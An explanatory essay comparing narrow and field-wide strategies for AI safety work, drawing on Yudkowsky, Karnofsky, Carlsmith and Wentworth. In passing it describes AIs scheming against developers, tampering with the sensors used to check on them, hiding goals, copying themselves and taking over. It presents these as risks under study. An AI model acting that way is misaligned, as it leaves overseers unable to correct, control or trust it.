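# Narrow and systemic strategies for contributing to AI safety

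## What separates a narrow strategy from a systemic one?

AI safety is the field concerned with preventing or reducing the harms of artificial intelligence. Its members study how AI systems behave, look for ways to train them to behave better, propose rules for the companies that build them, and recruit or fund others to do this work. Someone who wants to contribute can take a narrow strategy and work on a small, well-defined piece of the problem, or take a systemic one and try to change the field itself, including how many people it has, what they work on, and which rules and incentives surround them.

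Suppose two people have the same skills (both are decent programmers who know some machine learning) and the same year to spend.

Ruth spends her year testing inoculation prompting, which means telling a model during training to misbehave in some mild way. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) explains that a model that misbehaves mildly can become more inclined to bad behaviour of every kind. The instruction is meant to prevent this. A model that cheats because it was told to is following instructions, so the cheating is less likely to turn into a general habit. By the end of the year, Ruth can train one model with the technique and one without, run both through the same tests, and compare the results.

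Tom thinks the field puts too much effort into techniques of this sort and too little into problems such as what happens when thousands of AI agents from different companies interact. He spends his year trying to move researchers and money towards that problem by writing, talking to funders and organising a workshop. If it works, dozens of people may do different research for a decade. If only five change topic, he will have trouble finding out whether he was the reason.

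A **narrow strategy**, like Ruth's, focuses on one bounded problem, such as a training technique, a measurement or a single rule, and its success can be judged on its own. A **systemic (or field-wide) strategy**, like Tom's, aims to change the conditions under which all safety work happens, including the field's size and priorities, company incentives, law and public opinion.

### What the field does, and who does it

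People disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, which would include work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation. They also show that many people in the field talk and act as if it covered only catastrophic risks from future systems. Arb Research uses a narrower definition for its own review, which covers technical work against large unintended effects of future systems and leaves out policy and deliberate misuse. The boundary matters more to Tom than to Ruth because he needs to know which field he is trying to influence, while her experiment stays the same under any of these definitions.

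Under the wide definition, some of the work is theoretical, such as catalogues of possible harms, arguments about whether advanced systems would pursue goals at odds with human ones, and proposals for governance. Much of it is measurement. Researchers test what a model can do, attack it as a malicious user would ("red-teaming"), or trace the computations inside it ("interpretability"). Others try to change the models, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or training on human judgements of a model's answers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe research on "scalable oversight", or how people could supervise systems that know more than they do.

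Much of the hands-on training work happens inside the companies that build the models. Arb Research puts the staff who adjust models by optimising their output at more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense", most of them in the companies' own training teams. University groups, non-profits and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also take part. Other people support the field by running fellowships, courses, events and grant programmes, and the largest funder is Coefficient Giving. *Building the field of AI safety*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people working full time on the risks of advanced AI at over a thousand by 2025.

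### Target, directness and ambition

Arguments about strategy tend to conflate how targeted, how direct, and how ambitious the work is. Targeted work aims at one subproblem rather than the whole field. Direct work means doing the research rather than enabling others to do it. Ambitious work would, if it succeeded, provide a full solution rather than a small improvement.

Issawiki's *How meta should AI safety be?* describes its writer's indecision between two approaches. One is to make the field a pleasant and well-organised place to become a researcher, on the theory that a better community will produce better work. The other is to focus doggedly on the problem itself, because time is short and capable people are few. The choice is about how directly to work on the problem, although it feels like a choice between the big picture and the small one. Someone who chooses the dogged focus still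 has to decide what to focus on, and whether to try to solve it or only to improve matters a little.

The forum post *PSA we can do better* calls enabling work, such as training newcomers and building infrastructure, a "force multiplier". One of its writers compares the field to the card game Balatro, where the score is the number of chips times a multiplier. Even a huge multiplier gives a poor score when there are very few chips, and enabling work similarly depends on there being enough other work to multiply.

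Strategies that involve direct research on the same subproblem can still differ in ambition. For example, some interpretability researchers want to reverse-engineer a model completely, so that they can write down the algorithm it runs. Others apply lightweight tools to a concrete problem, such as detecting a hidden goal, and hope for an effect they can measure soon. Arb Research lists this second approach as pragmatic interpretability.

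| Piece of work | Target | Directness | Ambition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing inoculation prompting on one model | One subproblem | Direct | Small improvement |
| Reverse-engineering a model completely | One subproblem | Direct | Full solution to that subproblem |
| Mentoring two interpretability students | One subproblem | Enabling | Small improvement |
| A one-page proposal that all developers publish safety tests before release | Whole field | Direct | Small improvement |
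| A fellowship that trains people for every branch of safety work | Whole field | Enabling | Large improvement |
| A mathematical theory of aligned agents | Alignment as a whole | Direct | Full solution |

Whether a rule is narrow or systemic depends on how much would change if it worked, though some cases will be borderline. The one-page proposal takes only a week to write, but its target is the whole field. If a legislature adopts it, every developer faces a new incentive and every outside researcher has new evidence to use. A rule on how companies should log one kind of test failure is narrow, because one can check whether the logs exist and whether they catch the failures.

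The Learning-Theoretic Agenda, in the last row, fits neither definition well, so "narrow" and "systemic" do not account for all safety work. Its researchers want a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that covers both humans and the AIs people would want, defines what it means for two such agents to be aligned, and leads to formal requirements for a training method. This is very ambitious direct work. It is not systemic, because it aims at a technical problem rather than the conditions of the field. It is not narrow either, because the problem is unbounded and there is no test to run at the end of a year.

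A single piece of work can also both contribute directly and enable others to contribute. 80,000 Hours cites SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Drafting it was direct policy work, but the bill also started a wide public debate and was probably the first contact many policymakers had with the core topics of AI governance. Similarly, an academic who spends most of the week on research may also train dozens of students.

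### Broad and targeted attempts to shape the future

The contrast between narrow and systemic work resembles an earlier distinction in philosophy. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) argued that, from a global perspective, what matters most is how humanity's descendants develop over millions of years or more. He distinguished very broad ways of trying to affect that development from very targeted ones.

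Beckstead places approaches to shaping the far future on a spectrum from broad to targeted. Broad approaches rely on the unforeseeable benefits of ripple effects. In his example, curing a child's blindness helps the child, but also the parents who get time back, the people who later gain from the child's work, and then the people they affect. Targeted approaches aim at a more specific effect on the far future, or at a fairly narrow class of ripple effects. Improving education for talented young people is broad, trying to prevent an asteroid from hitting the Earth is targeted, and teaching children to be good stewards of the future falls somewhere in between.

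In a talk that July, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013), he drew the contrast slightly differently, between working on the specific pivotal challenges humanity will face and working on its general capacity to deal with whatever challenges come. Which is better is a separate dispute, and he and the philosopher Toby Ord have given reasons that favor different answers.

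By this measure, Ruth and Tom are both near the targeted end, far from someone improving schools, because both want to reduce the danger from one technology. The choice between narrow and systemic safety work is a smaller version of Beckstead's contrast within a single cause. An argument for broad work in his sense therefore doesn't automatically support systemic work on AI safety. For example, an argument that humanity should become wiser in general gives Tom no particular reason to redirect grants for AI research.

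### Many steps or many paths

Wiblin (2015), in *What is a ‘broad intervention’ and what is a ‘narrow intervention’?*, lists six things that people might mean by "broad". A plan may have a long or a short route to its effect, and it may have many routes or few. It may work in a wide variety of futures or in only one. It may have many steps that could easily fail to happen, or only a few, and those steps may come early, when failure wastes less effort, or late. Finally, it may start narrow and then widen, or start wide and then narrow.

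Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Comment on ‘What is a “broad intervention”’*, proposed using "direct" and "indirect" for the length of the path from an intervention to its effect, and "narrow" and "broad" for the number of paths. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, uses the terms the same way and adds examples. Promoting peace is broad and indirect because it could reduce the risk of human extinction in countless ways, each through a long sequence of events. Handing out bed nets against malaria is narrow and direct because it saves lives in one way and in a few steps.

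Bed nets also show that a plan is broad or narrow only relative to its goal. If the goal is to prevent deaths from mosquito bites, nets have one path to it. Wiblin classifies a bed-net charity as "broader" because he has in mind the goal of empowering humanity in general, and every healthy child opens new paths to that. People who disagree about a label may therefore have different goals in mind.

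The two dimensions matter because extra steps make a plan less likely to succeed, while extra paths to the same result make it more likely. Suppose a plan needs four independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. It succeeds with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If three separate chains of this kind could each bring about the same result, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79%. Cotton-Barratt was particularly suspicious of work that is both indirect and narrow because it relies on a single long chain, so one mistake anywhere in the reasoning can make the whole plan fail.

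The calculation makes systemic plans look somewhat better than they are, because real paths often share a step and fail together if that step fails. Wiblin's example is lobbying on education policy, which may have many benefits, all of which depend on changing the law. He also warned that people with broad plans tend to ignore whether the final result is good at all. If better forecasting turned out to be harmful, a plan with many paths to it would do more harm.

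### Four ideas for thinking about impact

*Marginal impact* is the difference made by one more unit of effort, given all the effort already being made. A restaurant with one cook gains a lot from a second, but a restaurant with twelve cooks and four stoves gains nothing from a thirteenth. Much of the disagreement about directness is about how much of each kind of work is already being done. The forum post *PSA we can do better* calls for more direct work and only a small number of force multipliers. 80,000 Hours reports, from conversations with leaders of organisations in the field, that too many people choose direct roles and that good field-builders are hard to hire. The post rests on its writers' impressions, and a commenter had the opposite impression, while 80,000 Hours is itself a field-building organisation. Both sources accept that each kind of work is valuable but disagree about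 what the next person should do.

*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens with a contribution and what would have happened without it. Beckstead's example is Thomas Edison's light bulb. Another inventor would eventually have come up with it, so the difference Edison made was that people had electric light sooner. Similarly, a person who helps ten others get jobs in AI safety may have added fewer than ten people to the field, since some of them might have found their own way there.

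*Expected value* is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a one in a hundred chance of winning £50 has an expected value of 50p, although it will win either £50 or nothing. Expected value can be used to compare long shots with safe bets. For example, a 1% chance of preventing 1,000 injuries has the same expected value as preventing ten for certain. Beckstead applies the measure to humanity as a whole, where an x% risk of a catastrophe that ends the future reduces the future's expected value by x%.

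A *theory of change* is the chain of steps by which someone expects a piece of work to reduce risk. The bed-net charity's is simple. It hands out a net, a family hangs the net over a bed, and mosquitoes cannot reach the sleeper. Ruth's is longer. Her technique has to work in her tests, keep working in larger models, be adopted in some company's training process, and then prevent misbehaviour that would have done real damage. Arb Research lists around ten assumptions behind inoculation prompting, including that progress is generally smooth, that deceiving people is hard for a model without practice, and that training for wanted behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour. If the important ones are false, Ruth can get an excellent result and leave the world no safer. Tom's chain depends on other people at nearly every step. Funders have to listen to him, researchers have to change topic, and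 the problem he picked has to be worth the move.

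## Can small improvements change the outcome, or is a complete plan needed?

Suppose Ruth's year goes well and every large developer starts using inoculation prompting. How much this improves humanity's chances depends on how good they already were. Five extra marks matter a lot to a student near the pass mark, but hardly at all to one who would otherwise miss it by sixty. People who expect small contributions to help mostly think that humanity is near the pass mark or that nobody knows where it is, while those who ask for a complete plan tend to think that humanity is on course to miss it by a long way.

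### The logistic success curve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, put this idea in the form that people in the field still debate. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) is a dialogue about an imaginary start-up that has raised $100 million to build drones that fly around buying and selling things. Its head, Mr Topaz, has not thought seriously about how people might trick the drones into handing over money, and he dislikes the subject. Amber, an investor, asks a security expert called Coral for tips to pass on to him. Amber says that even raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot to the people who need the drones.

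Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against success start at 1,000,000 to 1, some tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. But if a project has a 15% chance, Coral thinks it could make a lot of sense to look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15% chance to about 47%.

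The curve appears when one writes the chance of success, p, in terms of its log-odds, x. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, x = ln(p / (1 − p)), and solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

At even odds, x is zero. Multiplying the odds by a fixed number always adds the same amount to x, so Coral's fivefold improvement adds about 1.6 wherever the project starts. The resulting change in p varies greatly with the starting point, because the graph of p against x is an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle.

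| Starting chance of success | Log-odds | Gain from adding 0.1 to the log-odds | Gain from a fivefold improvement in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | −13.8 | 0.00001 points | 0.0004 points |
| 1% | −4.6 | 0.1 points | 3.8 points |
| 10% | −2.2 | 0.9 points | 26 points |
| 50% | 0 | 2.5 points | 33 points |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.9 points | 7.8 points |

If Ruth's technique adds 0.1 to the log-odds, it raises a 50% chance by about 2.5 percentage points and a 1% chance by about 0.1 percentage points. The same work therefore raises the chance roughly 25 times as much when it starts at 50% as when it starts at 1%.

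Effort at 1% can still be worthwhile as part of a larger joint effort. Getting from 1% to 50% takes about 4.6 units of log-odds, or 46 contributions the size of Ruth's. Together they add 49 percentage points, which is slightly more than one point each and about ten times what the first adds alone. So when the odds are low, the average contribution to a large joint effort adds far more than the first one does. From even odds onward, each further contribution adds a little less than the one before.

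That gives Tom an argument for trying to move the whole field. If the world is at 1%, Ruth's contribution becomes much more valuable when dozens of others make theirs too, which is what he is trying to arrange. But he has to succeed in getting dozens of people to contribute. A campaign that yields three contributions of 0.1 raises the chance from 1% to about 1.3%, so a systemic strategy that only partly succeeds can also leave the world on the flat part of the curve.

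Coral doesn't recommend a bigger campaign to advise Mr Topaz, either. Someone with the right habits of mind would have to be a co-founder, because an outside adviser has to win an argument every time something needs to change. A secure product would also take at least 50% longer to build, or two years longer, whichever is less. Coral concludes that people who need secure drones need a different project, led by someone else. Many demands for a complete plan rest on the same reasoning, that people should look for another starting point when the odds are bad enough.

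### Measuring effort in log-odds

By 2022 Yudkowsky thought that humanity was close to the bottom of the curve. He proposed that people judge their work by how much it adds to the log-odds of survival, and called this attitude "dying with dignity". In base-2 logarithms, each doubling of the odds adds one bit, so a project that doubles a minuscule chance of survival adds one bit even though the percentage still rounds to zero.

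The unit lets someone who believes the odds are a million to one still tell a better project from a worse one, and add up several people's contributions without knowing where on the curve they will end.

Log-odds are a poor substitute for the chance of survival when the starting odds are uncertain. Suppose the chance of survival is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. One project would add 0.2 to the log-odds, but only in the first case, and another would add 0.1, but only in the second. The first project is twice as good in expected log-odds, but it raises the expected chance of survival by only about 0.1 percentage points, compared with about 1.2 for the second. Log-odds give equal weight to a gain in a nearly hopeless world and a gain in a balanced one, but people who want to survive should give more weight to the gain in the balanced world because it raises their chance of survival more.

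In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts the bleak odds and the goal of maximising log-odds for the sake of argument, but objects to the attitude. He finds the phrase "die with dignity" depressing and demotivating, and so unlikely to help him pursue that goal. His title borrows a term from card games, where a player's "outs" are the cards that could still turn a losing hand into a winning one.

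### A plan or a playbook

Holden Karnofsky has given the fullest case for small improvements, and he has a large financial interest in part of it. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, and in 2025 joined Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. His wife is Anthropic's president and one of its co-founders. In an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Rob Wiblin put the family's stake in the company at tens of millions of dollars, and possibly hundreds of millions. Karnofsky called the worry about bias legitimate and said people should weigh his arguments without trusting him.

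Karnofsky's essay *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) predates his move to the company, though he already disclosed his wife's position and her equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In it he distinguishes a plan from a playbook. A plan suits a situation, such as starting a company, in which failure is the default and success requires several things that will not happen by themselves. He doesn't think AI risk is like that, because he sees a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. So he thinks people need a playbook, a set of measures that each help a little if they go slightly well and a lot if they go very well, even if people neglect the others.

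He fills it with four kinds of work. The first is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. A small success would be modest progress on methods such as having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge, so that training rewards fewer answers that merely look good. He thinks the first systems with roughly human abilities might be fairly easy to align, in which case modest progress could determine whether they are aligned. A large success would be a technique that keeps working on systems far more capable than people and costs so little that any company could use it. He thinks this is unlikely to happen soon.

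Karnofsky is willing to start with quite bad standards and monitoring. He imagines a voluntary rule that if an AI seems able to copy itself and survive without human help, its developer must have strong evidence that it is secure and aligned before releasing it or building a much larger one. In his scenario, several leading companies sign up, for good reasons or for publicity, and those that refuse begin to look odd. Companies could evade the rule, but it would still make careless scaling more awkward and safety research more valuable to them. If standards were very successful, governments would take on the voluntary system's staff and rules, and the United States might enforce the rules abroad with anything from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare. Karnofsky concedes that standards might slow the careful companies and let the careless ones pass them. In the 2025 interview, he said that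 even moderate attempts at regulation had met intense hostility and failed.

The third measure is a successful but careful AI company, and Karnofsky's conflict of interest matters most here. At a small scale, such a company could pay for safety research and work out practices that its competitors copy. At a large scale, it could get several months ahead of everyone else and use that lead to do a huge amount of alignment research with its own systems. Karnofsky calls this the trickiest and potentially most harmful item on his list, because an AI company can do almost unlimited damage and outsiders can't reliably tell whether its leaders will behave well.

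For information security, he thinks a handful of very good people could make stealing a powerful model difficult and unreliable, even for a government. He admits that the idea of a large success barely applies here. His best example is one he calls somewhat far-fetched, in which someone builds an environment secure enough to hold misaligned AIs considerably more capable than humans.

The weight of the essay rests on the claim that each measure helps even if the others go badly. That is easiest to accept for security, because a stolen model is dangerous whatever happens in alignment research. It is harder to accept for standards, which ask companies to show that their systems are aligned and therefore depend on somebody knowing how to show it. (Whether one unsolved part can hold back all the rest is the problem of bottlenecks, which needs its own treatment.)

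### Success without dignity

Karnofsky answered Yudkowsky's phrase with "success without dignity", meaning that humanity could respond to AI foolishly and still get a good outcome. In the interview he compares this with COVID-19, where he thinks much of the policy response made no sense and some did harm, but vaccines arrived quickly and reduced the danger a lot. Climate change might turn out similarly if solar power becomes cheap enough to make up for bad policy.

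Karnofsky's scenario for AI has two phases. In the first, developers have systems with roughly human abilities. Some of these may want things that people don't want, but that alone does not make them try to seize power. Plenty of humans would like to rule the world, and most of them follow the rules and do useful work because they have no realistic way to do so. Fairly simple precautions might therefore be enough to get useful work out of such AIs. In the second phase, people face systems far more capable than themselves. By then the earlier systems may have done thousands or millions of person-years of work, which Karnofsky hopes would include alignment research, much better evidence about the risks, and ways for rival developers to check that each is keeping an agreement.

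Wiblin objected that this sounded like a long shot because the dangers come one after another. A world that avoids misaligned AI still has to prevent people from using obedient AI to take power, and then deal with any dangers from a burst of new inventions. Karnofsky replied that the dangers are linked, since AIs that cooperate on the first problem can help with the others. He also expects a lot of harm along the way but doesn't see why most of it would end civilisation.

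Wiblin also raises a more difficult objection to narrow work, which is that if the most reckless developer determines the outcome, making the careful ones more careful achieves little. Karnofsky replies that good techniques spread and that the side with most of the resources normally wins. For example, police face more constraints than criminals, yet most countries have reasonable law and order. He accepts that biological weapons may be an exception because attack could be much easier than defence.

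The police analogy holds only while the police stay ahead. Wiblin pointed out that AI progress might speed up so sharply that one developer leaves the rest behind, and holding 90% of the world's resources one year might then count for little the next. Karnofsky replied that a careful developer might be the one to get ahead, though he said this would involve luck. His reply is fair for someone who claims only a decent chance of success, but it would not reassure anyone who wanted the chance of disaster to be small.

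According to the summary 80,000 Hours published with the interview, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that things go well even if humanity remains reckless. In conversation he was less exact and a little more hopeful, saying that "we'll probably get a happy ending" even after doing a horrible job, though he called this a subjective guess. When Wiblin asked him to imagine a rational response to AI, he scored the actual response close to 0 out of 10. He is therefore hopeful because he thinks the problem leaves room for mistakes, and he has very little confidence in the people handling it.

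If the odds were even, the world would be on the steepest part of Yudkowsky's curve, where a small contribution helps most. This explains how Karnofsky can be both horrified by the risk and enthusiastic about modest measures.

### Marginal improvements and paradigm shifts

Wiblin also asked Karnofsky to choose between the two strategies. One is to seek incremental improvements in techniques, company policies and internal rules. The other is to seek a shift in how governments see AI, strong enough to produce strict rules for everybody. Karnofsky gave what he called the "wussy" answer, that both were valuable and he would generally let personal fit decide. His reason was that it is hard to tell which has more impact, so people have little reason to go against what they are good at.

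He gave reasons why the strategies help each other. Testing a safety measure inside one company can reveal its faults before it becomes law, and studying real systems may produce evidence that persuades a government. Public alarm makes companies more willing to adopt modest measures, even if the ambitious law never passes.

Karnofsky's favourite precedent comes from farm animal welfare. When Open Philanthropy entered that field, many campaigners were trying to persuade individuals to become vegan and probably hoped for an eventual ban on factory farming. The campaigners it funded asked companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. Companies agreed quickly, others followed, and Karnofsky estimates adherence at about 50%, perhaps more. He regards this as Open Philanthropy's most successful programme. It aimed to make things better without making them good, and he says anyone who copies the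 approach has to be comfortable with that.

The precedent supports the claim that small, cheap requests are easier to win, but it doesn't show that winning them is enough. A hen outside a cage is better off whatever happens to the other hens, whereas a safety measure meant to prevent a catastrophe achieves its main purpose only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. Karnofsky sees no way to reduce the risk from AI to a low level without government policy, since only rules that bind everyone can take developers out of a race. So he defends marginal work as a way to improve mediocre odds, and his view implies that good odds require systemic change.

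### Many possible difficulties

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion without committing himself to even odds. (Like Karnofsky, Carlsmith went from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic.) In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith separates how hard the problem is from how well people respond to it. Nature determines the "problem profile", which includes facts such as which kinds of training produce an AI that schemes against its developers. The "competence profile" is the part that people can change. The overall chance of avoiding failure is then a sum over all the problems that humanity might turn out to face:

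P(no failure) = Σ P(problem i) × P(no failure, given problem i)

He concludes that people should make small improvements in competence wherever these add most to the total. He suspects that aiming instead to guarantee safety under the worst possible technical assumptions may be too difficult to be the best use of an additional person's time.

Small improvements can raise the chance of success even if a partial solution is no use, because nobody knows in advance how hard the problem is. Suppose its difficulty is equally likely to be any level from one to ten, and humanity succeeds only if its competence is at least as high as the difficulty. Competence of six fails completely against a difficulty of seven. But before the level is known, each extra unit of competence, up to ten, raises the chance of success by ten percentage points.

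The result depends on spreading the probability evenly. For someone who puts 99% on level ten and divides the last 1% among the other nine, going from four to five adds about 0.1 percentage points, and going from nine to ten adds 99. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and complains that many approaches to alignment amount to a plan to die if it is.

He breaks competence down into safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint, supported by how well society functions in general. He illustrates this with explorers in a dark cave, where slime on the walls gives off poison gas when touched. They need a lamp that melts the slime (safety progress), a torch to see it with (risk evaluation), and the discipline to stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint). A slightly better torch helps in many caves, but not if the explorers won't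 stop walking. In this analogy, Ruth is improving the lamp. The value of her work depends on the explorers' discipline, which is closer to what a systemic strategy tries to change.

Carlsmith also describes "waystations", which fall between a plan and a playbook. A waystation is an intermediate goal that would make the remaining work much easier, such as a global pause in frontier AI development, or safe AI systems that can do alignment research themselves. People can pursue several at once, and no single person or act has to save the world.

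### The starting odds and the shape of the curve

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares think the odds are too low for this. In a passage from January 2024 that Carlsmith quotes, MIRI reported their shared belief that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They would have people enhance human intelligence first, for instance by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. As Carlsmith understands it, the strategy that MIRI's leaders favour starts with a global pause, partly because such enhancement could take a long time. (The organisation's own change of direction is a separate story.)

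This is a plan in Karnofsky's sense, since none of its steps will happen by default. However, a pause needs political will that governments have not shown, and Carlsmith doubts that enhanced humans would be safe merely because their motives are human. He suggests that people mostly feel safe around one another because society limits what any individual can do. Suppose, for illustration, that the whole plan has a 4% chance of working. Someone who puts humanity's chances at 0.1% without it would see a fortyfold improvement and clearly the thing to work on, while someone who starts from 50% would see a plan that is unlikely to work and shouldn't take too many people away from everything else.

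So part of the disagreement is about the starting odds, and the rest is about how quickly the chance of success rises as work accumulates. The formula for p doesn't settle the second question because it leaves open how much a year of work adds to the log-odds. Suppose that 50 units of work give a 50% chance of success. If each unit adds 0.1 to the log-odds, then 40 units give a 27% chance and 60 give 73%. If each unit adds 1, then 40 units give less than 0.01% and 60 give more than 99.99%. Both curves are logistic, but on the second the chance of success stays close to zero until nearly 50 units are done, so most of the work appears useless until then.

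Karnofsky thinks that Yudkowsky has something like the second curve in mind because he believes an advanced AI would inevitably optimise the world for some goal without restraint. In that case everyone dies unless the goal is exactly right, so getting it nearly right doesn't help. Karnofsky disagrees with this view and says he has tried hard to understand it and failed. He thinks an AI can be misaligned without seeking power, as most people are, and that partial success is therefore possible. Soares has argued to him that an AI could not reach human-level intelligence without acquiring power-seeking motives. Karnofsky's argument relies on AIs that are misaligned but don't seek power, and if Soares is right, there would be few or none at human level.

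Karnofsky recalled old charts that showed AI passing almost at once through the range between a foolish person and Einstein. By July 2025, he said, researchers had spent two and a half years with systems clever enough to be worth studying but not clever enough to take over. The longer such a period lasts, the more chances people have to fail, learn and try again, so small improvements can make more difference. People learn much less from it about systems that could take over, and Karnofsky did not claim to know how long it would last or whether training methods would stay as relatively benign as he thought they were.

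Someone who can't decide between the two sides can estimate how much their work would help under each. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 90% chance that the world has a 1% chance of a good outcome, and a 10% chance that it has a 50% chance. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds then raises the chance of a good outcome by about 0.34 percentage points on average, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from the 50% case. It seems to follow that she should choose her work as though the odds were even. Yudkowsky has warned against planning this way because people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. If Ruth also assumes that companies will adopt her technique and that it will work on much larger models, and gives each of these a one in three chance, she is planning for a world that she considers about 1% likely.

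## Does a small contribution help if the central problem is unsolved?

On the logistic curve, every contribution adds something, even if the gain is too small to notice. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, thinks that most small contributions add nothing, because whoever solves the hardest part of the problem will probably do it in a way that makes those contributions irrelevant. He explained this in February 2025 with a story about a road trip.

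### A drive to Los Angeles

Seven friends want to drive from San Francisco to a hotel in Los Angeles, in the days before online maps. One works on the central question of which main road to take, and eventually chooses Interstate 5, which runs inland. While she works on it, the others each plan another part of the trip.

One person finds a good route from Monterey to San Luis Obispo, because San Luis Obispo is much closer to Los Angeles, but Interstate 5 avoids that stretch. Another starts from the car park and looks for roads that go south, but the quickest way to Interstate 5 is to go east first. A third works backwards from the hotel, heading north and a little west, and comes close by luck but produces nothing the others can use. A fourth realises that they will need petrol and finds a station about halfway, in Paso Robles, but that is near the coast, so they fill up on Interstate 5 instead.

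Only two of the six helpers do anything useful. One buys snacks, and the other looks at the map for a part of the route that will matter whichever main road they take. There are only two easy ways through the mountains north of Los Angeles, Interstate 5 and the coastal Route 1, so she plans a route to the hotel from each. When her friend chooses Interstate 5, she already has the directions from there to the hotel.

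Wentworth thinks that research often goes the same way. His argument has four premises:

1. The field has a central problem, or bottleneck, that is much harder than the rest and limits progress on the whole.
2. A solution to any other part is useful only if it works together with whatever solves the central problem.
3. Nobody knows yet what that will be, and there are a great many possibilities.
4. Once someone solves the central problem, the remaining problems will look very different.

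If all four are true, a solution to some other part will most likely be worthless because it won't fit with anything else, unless its author chose that part with this in mind.

People who work on the central problem have more freedom, because they can make smaller problems worse and still help. If Interstate 5 had made petrol harder to find, the friends would have accepted that, since a new petrol station is easier to find than a new main road. A modest contribution doesn't have this freedom, so it is in one way harder to make than a major one. People who chose modest work to avoid the hard problem still face this difficulty.

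Wentworth allows two exceptions, which correspond to the two useful friends. People can provide general help that is useful under any approach, like the snacks, or they can pick a subproblem that will come up under most approaches and solve it in a way that fits most of them. One reader suggested better measuring instruments as an example of general help, since few people would have guessed how much a better magnifying glass would help medicine. Another thought the story was missing someone who delays disaster with methods that would fail on the hardest version of the problem, until somebody solves that version, and someone who tries to get the trip cancelled.

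None of this is a reason to prefer systemic work to narrow work. If solving the central problem is like reaching a hotel, planning a route there from a mountain pass is extremely narrow work, but it addresses the problem directly. Recruiting forty people to map the roads around Monterey can change the field a great deal without bringing anyone closer to a solution.

### Bottlenecks common to many plans

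Wentworth had already described how to look for the mountain passes in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022). His example is someone in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier, which the transistor later made possible. Nobody had done it, the existing theories didn't work, and the first attempts failed because of wrong assumptions that were hard to identify. There were no established steps to follow, as there are for a student who wants to become a doctor.

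Wentworth advises sketching several plans and looking for subproblems that block many of them. In 1940 he would have made sure he could build prototypes quickly, including from strange materials, and looked for ways to see the electric fields and charges inside them. When an experiment gave an odd result, he would have worked out which conditions reproduced it. He thinks this might have drawn attention to very pure silicon, the impurities engineers deliberately add to it, and the surfaces where different materials meet, all of which turned out to matter.

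He also gives an example from his own research. He had planned to align AI by aiming it at human values, and he worked mostly on abstraction (roughly, how a mind sorts the world into concepts) because he thought many plans would need it. He later came to think that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, was probably a better target. His research agenda barely changed, because the new plan also needed a theory of abstraction. He adds that the researchers Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had arrived at related questions from different agendas.

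This evidence is fairly weak. Wentworth chose the amplifier example when people already knew how to build amplifiers, and it is much easier to see in hindsight which tools would have helped. Three people in a small field can also converge on a question because they read each other's work. Still, the method takes little effort to try. If Ruth wrote down five ways someone might make very capable AI safe, she could at least check whether inoculation prompting would be useful in more than one of them.

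### Looking under the streetlight

Wentworth thinks few people in the field choose their problems this way. In his postmortem *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he accuses most of the field of "streetlighting". The word comes from a joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. In alignment, it means working on tractable problems rather than those most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

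He explains it partly by selection. Two newcomers each spend a few months on a problem. One chooses eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report information it has even when its trainers can't check. She learns why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. The other works on debate between AIs and gets small but tangible results. He continues, and so does his funding, partly because funders can measure progress more easily than importance. If this happens across a whole field, most people who stay will be working on easy problems, whether or not those problems are valuable.

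Wentworth suspects something similar happens inside companies. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI but also needs a safety strategy. Two respected thinkers offer him their views. One view implies that he shouldn't be racing, so he adopts the other, which could be loosely read as permitting it.

The other explanation is that people flinch away from problems they don't know how to start on. A researcher studying eliciting latent knowledge may notice that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and wonder whether people could do without trustworthy sensors. She sees no way to start, and within seconds her thoughts return to something easier. Wentworth thinks she justifies the easier work only afterwards, so if someone argues her out of one justification, she will soon offer another.

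He proposes a systemic remedy. He thinks recruiting through effective altruism clubs at universities pushed the field in the wrong direction, because the clubs bring in fairly typical science students who cannot get started on the hard problems. To correct this, he wants to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself and has studied very widely, and let them form a mostly separate community.

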